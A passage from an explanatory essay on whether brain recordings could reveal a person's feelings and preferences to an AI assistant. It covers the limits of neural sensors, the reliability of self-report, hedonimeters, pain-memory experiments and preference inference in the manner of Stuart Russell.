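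| A wireless implant of about 2013 | 2,500 nW |
| A commercial radio tag | 10,000 nW |

Electronics have improved since 2013, but the amplifier's power requirement comes from thermal noise in a simple transistor circuit, so better manufacturing alone won't remove it. The power is inversely proportional to the square of the noise the designer accepts, so accepting twice the noise would cut the power from 60 to 15 nW. If this doubled the total background noise, the sensor's range would shrink from about 130 to 110 micrometres, and the brain might need more sensors.

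The power also has to reach the sensor. Magnetic fields pass easily through tissue, but even a field of 1 tesla reversing a thousand times a second would supply only 15 millionths of a nanowatt to a coil 10 micrometres wide. Light carries more energy, but tissue scatters and absorbs it. Running a radio tag's circuits from a solar cell 10 micrometres wide would take about 300 kilowatts of light per square metre at the cell, some 300 times the intensity of bright sunshine.

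A sensor could instead get its power from glucose, as the brain does, but the glucose fuel cells available in 2013 would have continuously produced only about 0.02 nW from a square 25 micrometres wide. Ultrasound looks more promising, because safety limits allow up to 72 times as much power per unit area for ultrasound as for radio waves, and some crystals can turn more than 30% of a vibration's energy into electricity.

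### Getting the data out

If each neuron produces one bit every millisecond, to show whether it fired, the data rate for a human brain is

86 billion × 1,000 bits per second = 86 terabits per second

This could be an underestimate. Recording the shape of each spike might take ten bits, ten thousand times a second, which is 100 times as much data per channel. But most neurons are silent most of the time, so a sensor could save data by reporting only when they fire. For a neuron that fires five times a second at random, the information-theoretic minimum is about 45 bits per second instead of 1,000, which would reduce the total to about 4 terabits per second.

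Outside the head, eleven optical fibres could carry even 86 terabits per second, since a single fibre can carry more than a terabyte (8 terabits) per second, according to Marblestone and colleagues. The difficulty is getting the data through the tissue without overheating it.

Radio transmitters closer together than about one wavelength interfere with one another, and at 10 gigahertz the wavelength is 3 cm. Millions of them in a mouse's brain would in effect have to share a single channel. The minimum power for sending R bits per second through a channel of bandwidth W is

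P = kT × W × (2^(R/W) − 1)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The bandwidth matters enormously because it appears in the exponent. To send a mouse brain's 100 gigabits per second, a channel 4 gigahertz wide would need about 0.6 milliwatts, and one 2 gigahertz wide would need nearly 10 kilowatts. Using higher frequencies makes room for more bandwidth, but tissue absorbs them more strongly. The paper concludes that radio is not a viable way to get whole-brain recordings out, even for a mouse.

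Ultrasound has much shorter wavelengths, about 0.15 mm in the brain at 10 megahertz, so many transmitters could work side by side. Brain tissue weakens the signal by about 5 decibels per centimetre, so a signal from 5 cm deep in a human brain would arrive at about 1/300 of its original strength. Half a centimetre of skull would weaken a signal at this frequency by a factor of 100 billion, so the receiver would have to sit under the skull.

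The other candidate is infrared light, which scatters so much in tissue that light from different places takes distinguishable routes out, so many sensors could send data at once. But light gets out of a mouse's brain, which is less than a centimetre across, more easily than it gets out of the human amygdala.

The sensors would not need to transmit continuously if they could store their recordings. The paper discusses engineered molecules that would write a neuron's activity into a strand of DNA, like a ticker tape. Nobody had made this work in neurons by 2013. Someone would also have to retrieve and read the strands later, so the method would be of little use to an assistant that has to respond while the colleague is still angry.

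### Devices in animals

In 2013, Dongjin Seo, Michel Maharbiz and colleagues proposed neural dust, a design based on ultrasound. They imagined thousands of sensors, each 10 to 100 micrometres wide, scattered through the cortex. Each sensor would contain a crystal that turns ultrasound into electricity. The voltage of nearby neurons would change how the crystal reflects the sound, and a receiver under the skull would detect the echoes, so the sensors would not need their own transmitters. Several members of the team also co-wrote the paper on physical limits, so its assessment of ultrasound may be more favourable than other engineers' would have been.

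In 2016 they tested a working version, about 3 mm long, 1 mm wide and 0.8 mm thick, in anaesthetised rats. It recorded from a nerve and a muscle in the leg during short experiments. Its volume was nearly two million times that of the 11-micrometre cube, and it had not been implanted in a brain.

Engineers have since made smaller devices. In 2021, a team led by Brown University researchers described "neurograins", chips about half a millimetre wide that communicate by radio. They placed 48 of them on the surface of an anaesthetised rat's brain and recorded from them simultaneously.

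In 2025, engineers at Cornell University and Nanyang Technological University reported a device about 0.3 mm long and 0.07 mm wide that runs on light and sends its data as infrared pulses. It recorded from the cortex of awake mice for about a year. The device takes up less than a nanolitre, so at least 12 million would fit into 1% of a human brain's volume, or roughly one for every 7,000 neurons. Like any light-powered sensor, it would be much harder to use deep in a human brain than near the surface of a mouse's.

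The smallest devices stimulate neurons but don't record from them. Also in 2025, a team at MIT led by Deblina Sarkar attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers used near-infrared light to make them stimulate nearby neurons. Marblestone and colleagues had suggested a similar delivery method. But a device that only stimulates avoids the hardest parts of recording, which are amplifying a faint voltage and sending the data out.

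No one has yet built robots that can travel through the brain, position themselves beside its neurons and transmit measurements from all of them. No known law of physics rules out such a robot, but it would have to do everything an 11-micrometre sensor does and also steer, which would take more power. Existing devices that record are far too large to place beside every neuron, and those small enough to travel in the blood can't transmit their measurements.

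### What more sensors would add

Denser recording would capture activity that sensors outside the head miss. An implanted sensor detects nearby spikes within milliseconds, whereas fMRI would blur them together. It would also pick up currents whose magnetic fields cancel before they reach an MEG helmet, and it would work as well in the amygdala as in the cortex. If two feelings differ only in which of several neighbouring neurons fire, or in what order, implanted sensors may be the only way to tell them apart.

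Nobody knows how often feelings differ only in such fine detail. In all four pain patients, a single brain region was enough to distinguish high pain from low pain better than chance. Mood and pain also change slowly compared with spikes. In one minute, a whole-brain recording would produce about five quadrillion bits, while a rating from 0 to 10 contains at most 3.5 bits. Most of the recording would probably be irrelevant to the rating, and researchers would have to find the relevant part.

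To find it, they would need many more reports. The pain patient with the most data provided 452 ratings with matching recordings. Someone who rated her feelings every minute of a 16-hour day for a year would produce about 350,000 ratings, but a decoder with one weight for each neuron would have 86 billion weights. The shortage of ratings would therefore be far worse than with fMRI.

Sani's approach of compressing the signals first would help, but researchers would still need ratings to learn which compressed states go with which feelings.

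Recording single neurons would also make it harder to transfer a decoder from one person to another. Everyone has regions such as the subcallosal cingulate, but a particular neuron in one person's brain has no exact counterpart in another's. Researchers would have to train the decoder from scratch for each new person, or use coarser patterns that people share and lose much of the extra detail.

Even with a record of every spike in the colleague's brain, researchers would not know which spikes went with irritation until she told them when she was irritated. A decoder trained on her reports would repeat any mistakes in them.

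## Self-report as the standard for every decoder

To find the mistakes in the colleague's reports, researchers would need some other way of learning what she felt. One argument says that no decoder can provide it:

1. Researchers have to fit a decoder to some sign of the feeling, or check it against one.
2. The most direct sign is the person's own report.
3. Self-reports can be wrong.
4. So agreement with self-reports can't show that a decoder is more accurate than the person.

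If the argument is sound, a decoder could spare the colleague from answering questions, but nobody would have a reason to trust its output over her own report.

### Signs other than the report

A decoder seems to need some sign of the feeling, such as a rating, although researchers can group brain responses without one. Horikawa and colleagues scanned people watching emotional videos and had a program sort the brain responses into 27 clusters without using any ratings. Videos rated high on disgust tended to fall into a few clusters, as did those rated high on sexual desire. But the researchers needed the ratings to discover this, and they couldn't have named any of the clusters without them.

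That sign could be something other than a report, such as a situation, a movement or the effect of a drug. But we trust many of these signs because of what people have reported. The opioid experiment supports the pain signature because we already know that opioids relieve pain, and we know that largely because patients have said so.

Signs of a feeling can also conflict. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which volunteers who had taken a series of painful electric shocks were asked to take another. Some heard that the research was important, while others heard only that the experimenter was curious. The second group had little reason to agree, and may have justified agreeing by deciding that the shocks weren't so bad. Their skin reacted much less to the new shocks than the first group's, and they learned faster, but they didn't report significantly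 less pain.

The experiment can't show whether the shocks hurt less and the reports didn't reflect it, or the skin response fell while the pain stayed the same. A decoder trained on the reports would learn to ignore the drop in skin response, while one trained on the skin response would classify it as relief. Skin also responds to effort, heat and surprise, so a person's answer to a question about pain is a more direct measure, though not necessarily a more accurate one.

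### Errors about causes and errors about feelings

Nisbett and Wilson mainly wanted to know whether people can say why they do things. In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked for a cause give whichever one seems plausible, rather than observing the real one in themselves.

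Another experiment used a scene from the novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting certain descriptive passages made no detectable difference to how moved 152 students said they were. In this and two similar experiments, people said that at least some details that had no measurable effect had influenced them strongly.

The researchers used the students' reports of how moved they were as evidence that the students were wrong about what had moved them. So the experiment is evidence against reports of causes, but it depends on reports of feelings being accurate. The colleague may blame an email for irritation that comes from a bad night's sleep and still be right that she is irritated. A decoder of feelings requires accurate reports only of the feelings themselves.

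Even the evidence about causes is open to dispute. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argues that the results could reflect what participants thought the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson also say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

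A more serious threat to decoders is the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument, in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), that people make gross errors about their current experience even when they reflect on it carefully. He asks whether joy always feels much the same, and whether it is in the head or somewhere more visceral. Most people have felt joy many times, yet they find these questions harder to answer than how many wheels a car has.

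In Schwitzgebel's best-known example, his wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger in himself and finds none. But he is wrong, as he usually is in such situations, because she reads his face better than he introspects. He considers the possibility that he was angry, as his wife said, but was right that he didn't feel it. He might also have felt the anger and given it the wrong name. But he thinks people can err more directly, by misjudging the feeling itself.

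He doesn't say how he knows that his wife was right. Presumably he sometimes agrees with her once he has calmed down, or notices how he is handling the plates. If so, a later report and some behaviour together outweigh the original report, and a decoder might help correct a report in the same way.

Schwitzgebel accepts that it would be hard to be wrong about seeing red while looking at a bright red object in good light. Reports of severe pain are presumably about as reliable, and reports of mild irritation less so. A review of his later book *Perplexities of Consciousness* notes that introspection can fail by producing either a false belief or no belief at all. A rating scale hides the absence of a belief, because someone who has no idea how irritated she is can still tick 4.

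### Asking at random moments

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt thinks people can describe their experience well if researchers ask in the right way. In his method, descriptive experience sampling, a person carries a beeper that sounds at random times. She notes what she was experiencing just before the beep, and within a day an interviewer goes through the notes with her, trying to separate what she experienced from her theories about it. She doesn't have to explain her experience or generalise about her life.

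*Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, a text on Hurlburt's website, describes the debate he was entering as polarised. It quotes Nisbett and Wilson as saying the evidence allows us to ignore any argument based on introspection. On the other side, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon called verbal reports a rich source of data that researchers could combine with other data.

Sampling removes some sources of error, but the interviewer can still rely only on the person's own account of what she experienced, and the questions may influence her answers. In a 2007 book, Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel examined one woman's sampled moments together and still disagreed about how far to believe her. The beeper is useful for training a decoder because a sensor can record the same moment the person describes, but it yields only a handful of moments a day.

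### The feeling at the time and the feeling remembered

Reports made later can differ systematically from reports made at the time. In a 1996 study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and judged the total pain afterwards. The later judgments reflected the pain at its worst moment and in the last few minutes, and depended little on how long the procedure had lasted. Even if a decoder measured the pain correctly every minute, the sum would differ from these patients' later judgments.

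People can also fail to notice that they have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe students who wrote an essay against their own opinion and then moved towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. If feelings work the same way, a colleague who has cheered up by evening may remember feeling better in the afternoon than they did.

Re-watching may also introduce error. In the speech that El-Tawil and colleagues used, observers agreed better with ratings made after re-watching, but people can agree with observers because both rely on the same mistaken theory. In experiments by the psychologists Latané and Darley, people who overheard what sounded like a seizure were less likely to help if others could hear it too. The participants insisted that the others had made no difference, and people who only heard the experiments described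 also wrongly believed this.

A speaker who watches a recording of herself may similarly judge her feelings by how she looks and sounds. The rating she gave at the time is therefore probably the better label, though a rating that covers two minutes of talking depends partly on memory.

### How a perfect decoder would score

Random errors in reports limit how well any decoder can agree with them. Suppose that each report, R, is the true feeling, T, plus a random error, E, that is unrelated to the feeling:

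R = T + E

The reliability of the reports is the share of their variation that comes from the feeling, or var(T) ÷ var(R). If the colleague reports twice on the same moment and the two errors are independent, the correlation between her reports equals the reliability. The correlation between the feeling and one report is

corr(T, R) = var(T) ÷ (sd(T) × sd(R)) = sd(T) ÷ sd(R) = √reliability

where sd is the standard deviation. With a reliability of 0.7, this is √0.7, or about 0.84. A decoder that tracked her feeling perfectly would therefore correlate only 0.84 with her reports.

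If a decoder's errors are unrelated to the errors in people's reports, researchers can estimate its correlation with the feeling itself by dividing its correlation with the reports by the square root of the reports' reliability. The pain signature's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.74. If those ratings had a reliability of 0.7, the correlation with the pain itself would be about 0.88.

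But the errors may be related. A decoder might detect the brain activity involved in choosing a number, and so predict each report perfectly. It would then correlate 0.84 with the feeling, just as the reports do. Its correlation with the reports would be 1, while the perfect decoder of feelings would get only 0.84, so the less accurate decoder would look better.

In general, if a decoder correlates 0.84 with reports of this reliability, its correlation with the feeling could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. Agreement with one report per moment can't show that a decoder is more accurate than the person.

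Reliability is also hard to measure. The colleague may remember her first answer when she gives the second, or her feeling may have changed in between. Measuring brain responses twice raises the same difficulty. Horikawa and colleagues showed each video only once, partly because surprise wears off, so they couldn't estimate how much of the brain's response even a perfect model could have explained.

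### Beating a single report

Averaging several reports of the same feeling cancels some of the random error. The average of k reports with independent errors has a reliability of

k × reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × reliability)

| Reports averaged | Reliability | Correlation with the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Training a decoder has an effect similar to averaging several independent reports of the same moment, which a person can hardly give. Among many moments with similar brain activity, some reports will be too high and others too low, and the trained decoder's predictions will fall near the middle. Those predictions can therefore be less noisy than the reports used to train it.

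Researchers could show that a decoder tracks a feeling better than a single report does by collecting two reports for each moment. If the reports have a reliability of 0.7, the first correlates 0.70 with the second. A decoder that correlates 0.90 with the feeling would correlate 0.90 × 0.84 (the square root of 0.7), or about 0.75, with the second report, so it would predict that report better than the first report does. If all the errors are independent, this can happen only when the decoder is closer to the feeling than a single report is. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong, because repeated reports could show that a decoder is more accurate than any one of them.

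Combining a person's report with a less accurate decoder can measure a feeling better than the report alone. If the report correlates 0.84 with the feeling, the decoder correlates 0.6, and their errors are independent, the best weighted average of the two correlates 0.86. Combining the report with two other signs that are equally accurate and have independent errors would raise the correlation to 0.94.

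### Errors that every sign shares

Averaging several reports on the same moment doesn't remove an error they all share. Suppose the colleague likes to seem patient and understates her irritation when certain people are around. Of the variation in her reports, 60% comes from her feeling, 10% from this wish to seem patient and 30% from random error, and the three are unrelated. Two reports on the same moment correlate 0.70 because the feeling and the wish affect both. The average of her reports will never correlate more than 0.93 with her feeling, however many she gives.

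A decoder that tracked the feeling perfectly would now correlate 0.77 with a single report. One that tracked both the feeling and the wish would correlate 0.84, so testing against her reports would favour the decoder that reproduced her bias. Adding a camera and a wristband wouldn't help if researchers had trained the decoders for those devices on her reports too.

It might help to train the decoder only on reports she has no reason to distort, such as private ones, and then use it when her manager is in the room. If she said she was fine but the decoder's output was "irritated", there would be some reason to trust the decoder over her report. This assumes that the same brain activity goes with the same feeling in both situations, which a constructionist might doubt.

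Thermometers are an encouraging but imperfect precedent for decoders of feelings. People first trusted them partly because the readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold, and now trust them over their own skin. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a bowl of lukewarm water, it will feel cold to the first hand and warm to the second, though a thermometer gives a single temperature. Judging by touch, you would be wrong about the water's temperature but right about how it feels, and a decoder of feelings is supposed to measure how things feel.

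### An AI model compared with ratings

The title of the 2025 preprint by Du and colleagues claims that a multimodal AI reveals the brain's geometry of emotion "more accurately than human self-reports". That sounds like a counterexample to the argument.

Geometry here means which videos are emotionally similar to which. The claim rests on a comparison of two maps, one built from the odd-one-out choices of the model, Qwen2-VL, and the other from human ratings. The same algorithm made both maps, placing every video in a space with 30 dimensions. A map matches brain activity well if videos that are close together on it also produce similar activity, and the model's map generally matched better than the human one. The human ratings were averages from 9 to 17 online raters per video, who had rated their own feelings.

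The self-reports in the title are averages from strangers, so the result can't show that the model identified a viewer's feelings more accurately than the viewer did.

The model may also have had an advantage because its data were less noisy. Each video appeared in about 9,800 of the model's choices, while the human map was based on ratings from a few people per video. Du and colleagues found that the model still led when they combined the two kinds of human rating or used the original ratings without the algorithm, but neither check added more raters.

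Other results in the preprint suggest that the model's map partly describes what is on screen. A language model that received only written descriptions of the videos matched the brains less well. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that an AI needs sensory experience to represent emotion as the brain does, but we would also expect this result if visible content explained part of the match. They also edited videos by changing one dimension at a time, and lowering the dimension for sexual desire turned a runway model's underwear into a formal dress.

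The model's map was worse at recovering the emotions people reported than the map built from people's category ratings. The right category was among the three nearest 70% of the time on the model's map, compared with 99% on the human map. The comparison favours the human map because the categories came from the ratings used to build it. Still, the preprint doesn't show that the model is better at predicting what people say they feel.

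Horikawa and colleagues were more cautious about the same brain data. They wrote that the regions might represent either emotional experience or a judgment about what a scene is likely to evoke, such as recognising that a landscape could inspire awe. *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images* likewise links activity in visual regions to people's judgments of how pleasant or arousing pictures are, and states that studying the feelings the pictures provoke was not its aim.

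Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies*, tested whether ratings from people and from three AI models could predict brain activity in more than 80 viewers of each of three cartoons. For *The Present*, the models' ratings predicted activity in more regions than the human ratings did, but this didn't hold generally. For valence in *Partly Cloudy*, the human ratings predicted activity in more regions than any model's ratings did.

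Huang and colleagues warn that such counts don't show which source predicts better, because the study tested each source only against chance. The human raters were again a separate group from the viewers in the scanner. The raters averaged about 20 years old, while many of the viewers were children, the youngest aged three and a half.

Du and colleagues suggest collecting odd-one-out choices directly from people. If the people in the scanner made these choices twice about their own feelings, researchers could check whether the model predicts each person's second set better than their first set does.

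### The same pattern in another person

If a decoder passed every such test on Anna and Ben and researchers then used it on Carla, they would be assuming that the same pattern of brain activity means the same feeling in her.

There is some evidence that people's brains are alike in the relevant way. For each emotion, Horikawa and colleagues measured how well each brain region predicted the ratings. The correlation between two people's profiles was 0.62 for the same emotion and 0.44 for different emotions. Given one person's profile for an emotion, they could pick the matching profile from five of another person's 71% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. This shows that similar regions carry similar information in different people, but not that the people feel the same.

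Physicalists think that feelings depend entirely on the physical world, so they would say that two people in exactly the same physical state must feel the same. Real brains are never exactly alike, so physicalists have to say which differences matter. Some think a feeling is a particular kind of brain activity, and others think it is whatever plays a certain role in a person's thought and behaviour. A decoder could give the same output for Anna and Carla even if their brains differ in a way that matters on either view, because a scanner averages over many thousands of neurons. Physicalism also allows people who feel the same to have different brain patterns, so Carla could be in severe pain without showing Anna's pattern for it.

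The sceptic's objection remains even if the patterns match perfectly. Carla's 7 on a pain scale might feel like Anna's 4. Both learned to use the scale from things anyone can observe, such as injuries and other people's reactions, so they give the same number for the same burn and pull away equally fast. A decoder trained on their reports would predict both women's ratings, and no further report could reveal the difference.

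The physicalist can reply that if two people's brains are alike in every way that matters, nothing could cause their feelings to differ, and it is simpler to suppose that they feel the same. The sceptic will say that this assumes physicalism, since people can directly compare only their own feelings with a brain scan.

Experiments can't settle this dispute, but the doubt applies to Carla's words and face as much as to her brain scan, so it is no reason to prefer one of these over the others. The doubt matters less when a decoder is used to learn whether Carla feels better than she did an hour ago, because her scale doesn't have to match Anna's. It matters more when an AI has to decide which of them is in more pain, since that comparison requires a shared scale.

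## Whether a feeling tells what a person prefers

Suppose engineers overcame every difficulty so far and could record a person's feelings without error. The economist Francis Edgeworth imagined such an instrument in 1881. His hedonimeter would register how much pleasure someone felt from moment to moment and draw it as a curve. The happiness in an hour would be the area between the curve and a line marking zero:

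total = ∫ u(t) dt

where u(t) is the pleasure at time t, and unpleasant moments count as negative. According to Colander (2007), in *Retrospectives*, Edgeworth believed that utility was directly measurable and put his hopes in new developments in "physio-psychology".

From the colleague's hedonimeter, an assistant could learn how maddening she finds her spreadsheet, but not whether she would rather stop.

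### Experienced, remembered and decision utility

Edgeworth used "utility" to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. Later economists used it for the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call the first "experienced utility" and the second "decision utility". They add "remembered utility", which is how good or bad a person later judges an episode to have been.

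Economists dropped experienced utility, meaning how good or bad an experience feels, for two reasons. They thought nobody could measure it, and they thought nobody needed to, because rational people who want to feel good will choose whatever feels best. Kahneman and colleagues challenge the second reason with a hypothetical man who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him a painful shock. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between them. An observer couldn't tell from his choices that one toaster hurts him, but could tell immediately with a hedonimeter, an instrument that measures pleasure and pain.

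In this case the feeling is excellent evidence of what he would prefer if he knew the facts, because the toast is the same either way and only the pain differs.

Most choices involve episodes that last a while, so the readings have to be added up. Kahneman and colleagues show that the total is the area under the curve, as Edgeworth proposed, if the readings are on a suitable scale and three assumptions hold. The assumptions are that adding a neutral stretch of time to an episode doesn't change how good it is, that making any moment more pleasant never makes the whole worse, and that replacing one part with a part that has a higher total makes the whole better. In *Measuring the hedonimeter*, Skyrms and Narens (2019) propose using time to build this scale, much as decision theorists use chance. For example, if an hour of a middling feeling contains as much pleasure as 45 minutes of the best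 feeling and 15 minutes of the worst, we could place the middling feeling three quarters of the way up the scale.

The total also doesn't depend on order, so a day that starts badly and ends well scores the same as that day in reverse, though many people would prefer the first. Kahneman and colleagues can reply that the readings already include any pleasure people take in things getting better. But someone might prefer the improving day even if the readings showed no extra pleasure, and she wouldn't obviously be wrong.

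### Choosing the longer pain

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which the three kinds of utility differed. The experimenters asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice, once with each hand. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30, during which the experimenters secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students had the short trial first. All the students expected a third trial, and the experimenters let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

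Of the 32 people, 22 chose the long trial, although anyone trying to minimise pain would choose the short one. In a repeat with 37 new people, 24 chose the long trial.

During both trials the students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, the rating fell by at least two points in the last half-minute of the long trial. The table shows roughly what happened to these students, assuming their pain peaked at 60 seconds and then fell steadily.

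| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort at 60 seconds | about 8.5 | about 8.5 |
| Discomfort at the end | about 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Extra discomfort (points × seconds) | none | about 190 |
| Average of worst moment and last moment | about 8.5 | about 6.5 |
| Students who chose to repeat it | 4 | 17 |

In several experiments, including the colonoscopies in the previous section, the average in the fourth row predicted remembered utility fairly well. The other 11 students felt little or no relief as the water warmed. Their two averages were about equal, and six of the 11 favoured the short trial.

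The students had not enjoyed the last half-minute, and the relief of taking their hand out was greater after the short trial. Most could say correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use this when choosing.

If a student chose to repeat the long trial, an assistant booking his third trial could minimise his pain or follow his choice, but not both. The choice is weak evidence of what he wants, because it was probably based on a mistake. On average, the students said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, and they tended to say its coldest moment had been less cold. When Kahneman and colleagues showed people descriptions of a short and a long trial together, those people almost always chose the short one.

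The assistant should therefore tell the student what the dial recorded and ask him again. If he still wants the long trial, perhaps because the memory will last for years and the extra cold for half a minute, he is no longer confused. The assistant then seems to have no good grounds to refuse, even though following his choice means giving him more pain.

In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer than necessary in half of the examinations, without telling the patients. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant. Perrett (1999) argues in *Preferring more pain to less* that such results pose no serious ethical dilemma for physicians. The trial was partly meant to test whether a less unpleasant memory would make patients more willing to return for another examination.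 A patient could sensibly accept the extra minute to make herself more likely to return, but she would be doing it for her health, which a hedonimeter doesn't record.

These experiments covered only short episodes in which people had little to do but wait, and Kahneman and colleagues warn that the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. They also limit their theory to cases where someone has already decided that feelings are what matters.

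### Wanting without liking

Memory is one reason people choose things that don't feel best. Another is that wanting something and enjoying it seem to depend on partly separate systems in the brain, as the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s.

Much of Berridge and Robinson's evidence comes from rats, which lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much like human infants. They destroyed almost all the dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, in reward-related parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when sugar solution reached their mouths. In the opposite experiment, mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sweet food without showing more signs of liking it.

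Inferring liking from a rat's face raises the same doubts as inferring joy from a smile, and a rat can't tell us what it feels. But its facial reactions to taste are more than a fixed reflex, because they change with its needs. A rat short of salt reacts to a strong salty taste much as it does to sugar.

Berridge and Robinson use the distinction to explain addiction. They think repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, so craving grows while pleasure stays the same or fades. A decoder of activity in this system might detect craving well, but a researcher who labelled its output "reward" could easily mistake it for a measure of enjoyment. An assistant that relied on the label would keep offering a smoker cigarettes that she barely enjoyed.

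An assistant that acted on a measurement of what a person wants at a given moment wouldn't necessarily give her what she prefers. She may choose a cigarette at eleven at night and then choose at breakfast to keep none in the house. Even a perfect measurement of her wanting at eleven would not settle which choice the assistant should help her carry out.

### Predicting what people will buy

If some brain activity reflects wanting, it should predict choices. In 2007, Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned 26 adults with fMRI while they shopped with real money. Each person saw a product, then its price, and then chose whether to buy it. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region where dopamine acts, was higher for products that people liked. When the price seemed too high, activity rose in the insula and fell in part of the prefrontal cortex.

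These signals predicted purchases about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the scan, people also rated how much they wanted each product and said what they would pay for it. The ratings were a better guide to what they had bought, and adding the brain signals improved the prediction only slightly. (The comparison may flatter the ratings, since someone who has just bought a box of chocolates has a reason to say that she wanted it.)

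Brain activity may be more useful for predicting what other people will do. In 2017, Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Knutson scanned 30 people who were deciding whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Average activity in the nucleus accumbens helped to predict which projects later raised enough money online, while the volunteers' own choices did not. One explanation is that most people's initial interest in a project is similar, but their decisions then differ because of budgets, doubts and personal tastes. If so, the signal leaves out much of what distinguishes one person's preferences from another's, which an assistant working for the colleague needs to know.

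A scanner costing millions did worse at predicting an individual's purchase than asking the person two questions. The scanner would be more useful for someone who can't answer questions, but researchers could hardly check its predictions for that person.

### Preferences about things other than feelings

Some preferences aren't about feelings. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like. Someone in the machine would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while really floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they had done them.

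Promises are a more ordinary case. Suppose the colleague has promised a friend that she will look after his dog if he dies. She dislikes the dog, and nobody would know if she gave it away. She may still prefer to keep it, and she might refuse a pill that would make her forget the promise.

The strongest case involves events after a person's death. The colleague leaves her savings to a school and wants her executor to carry out the will. Her hedonimeter's recording from birth to death is the same whether he does so or steals the money, so no calculation on the recording could recover her preference. Better sensors wouldn't help, because nothing in her brain depends on what the executor does after her death.

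One reply from hedonists, who think only feelings matter to how well a life goes, is that our reactions to the machine are unreliable because we dislike change. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by telling people they were already in such a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. In one version of the story, which said little about life outside, nearly half chose to stay. That is many more than we would expect if contact with reality mattered to everyone above all else. But about half chose to leave, although they had no complaint about their life in the machine.

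Another reply is that the colleague cares about the school because it pleases her to think of the money arriving. We can test this by offering her a choice between making the real gift and being guaranteed to believe falsely that she made it, with equal pleasure either way. If she picks the real gift, she wants something besides the pleasure. A hedonist can reply that she picks it because the thought of being deceived is unpleasant while she is choosing. Perhaps people do always pick the option that feels best to think about. But then an assistant would have to measure how she feels about each option as she considers it, and a record of how she feels during the rest of her life would not be enough.

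A hedonist can also accept that she has these preferences but say that satisfying them does her no good unless it makes her feel better. This may be the best defence of hedonism. On this view, though, her feelings don't reveal her preferences, and an assistant that acted on it would sometimes have to overrule her for her own good.

### Reading preferences from behaviour or from the brain

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants AI systems to serve preferences rather than feelings. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, lists three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

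In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell counts almost everything people do as behaviour, including requests, writing, films and even an angry silence. A machine that treats its information about people's preferences as incomplete has a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off. People may also be uncertain about their own preferences. Russell has never tried durian, which some people love and others find disgusting, so he doesn't know whether he would like it.

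Inferring a preference from a choice is another reverse inference. Suppose an assistant has no idea whether the colleague prefers window or aisle seats, but assumes that she books the kind she prefers nine times in ten. After she books two window seats, the probability that she prefers them is

0.9² ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99

If a woman books a window seat nine times in ten, the obvious explanation is that she prefers the window. A far-fetched one is that she prefers the aisle and books the wrong seat nine times in ten. Both predict her bookings equally well, so no number of bookings can show which is right. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued from this kind of problem that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without assuming something about how rational the person is.

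Russell accepts that people are irrational but isn't much worried by this. He argues that if a chess champion like Garry Kasparov always takes an obvious win, it makes nonsense of the word "preference" to claim that he wants to lose every game and is bad at losing. So a machine should assume that people usually make the obvious choice when there is one, and interpret harder cases in light of what people find difficult. Lee Sedol lost at Go to the program AlphaGo because he couldn't find the winning moves, so his losses aren't evidence that he wanted to lose.

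This rule works quite well for the cold-water experiment. When both trials are described together, the choice is easy and people pick the shorter one. Choosing between two memories is harder, so a choice made that way should count for less.

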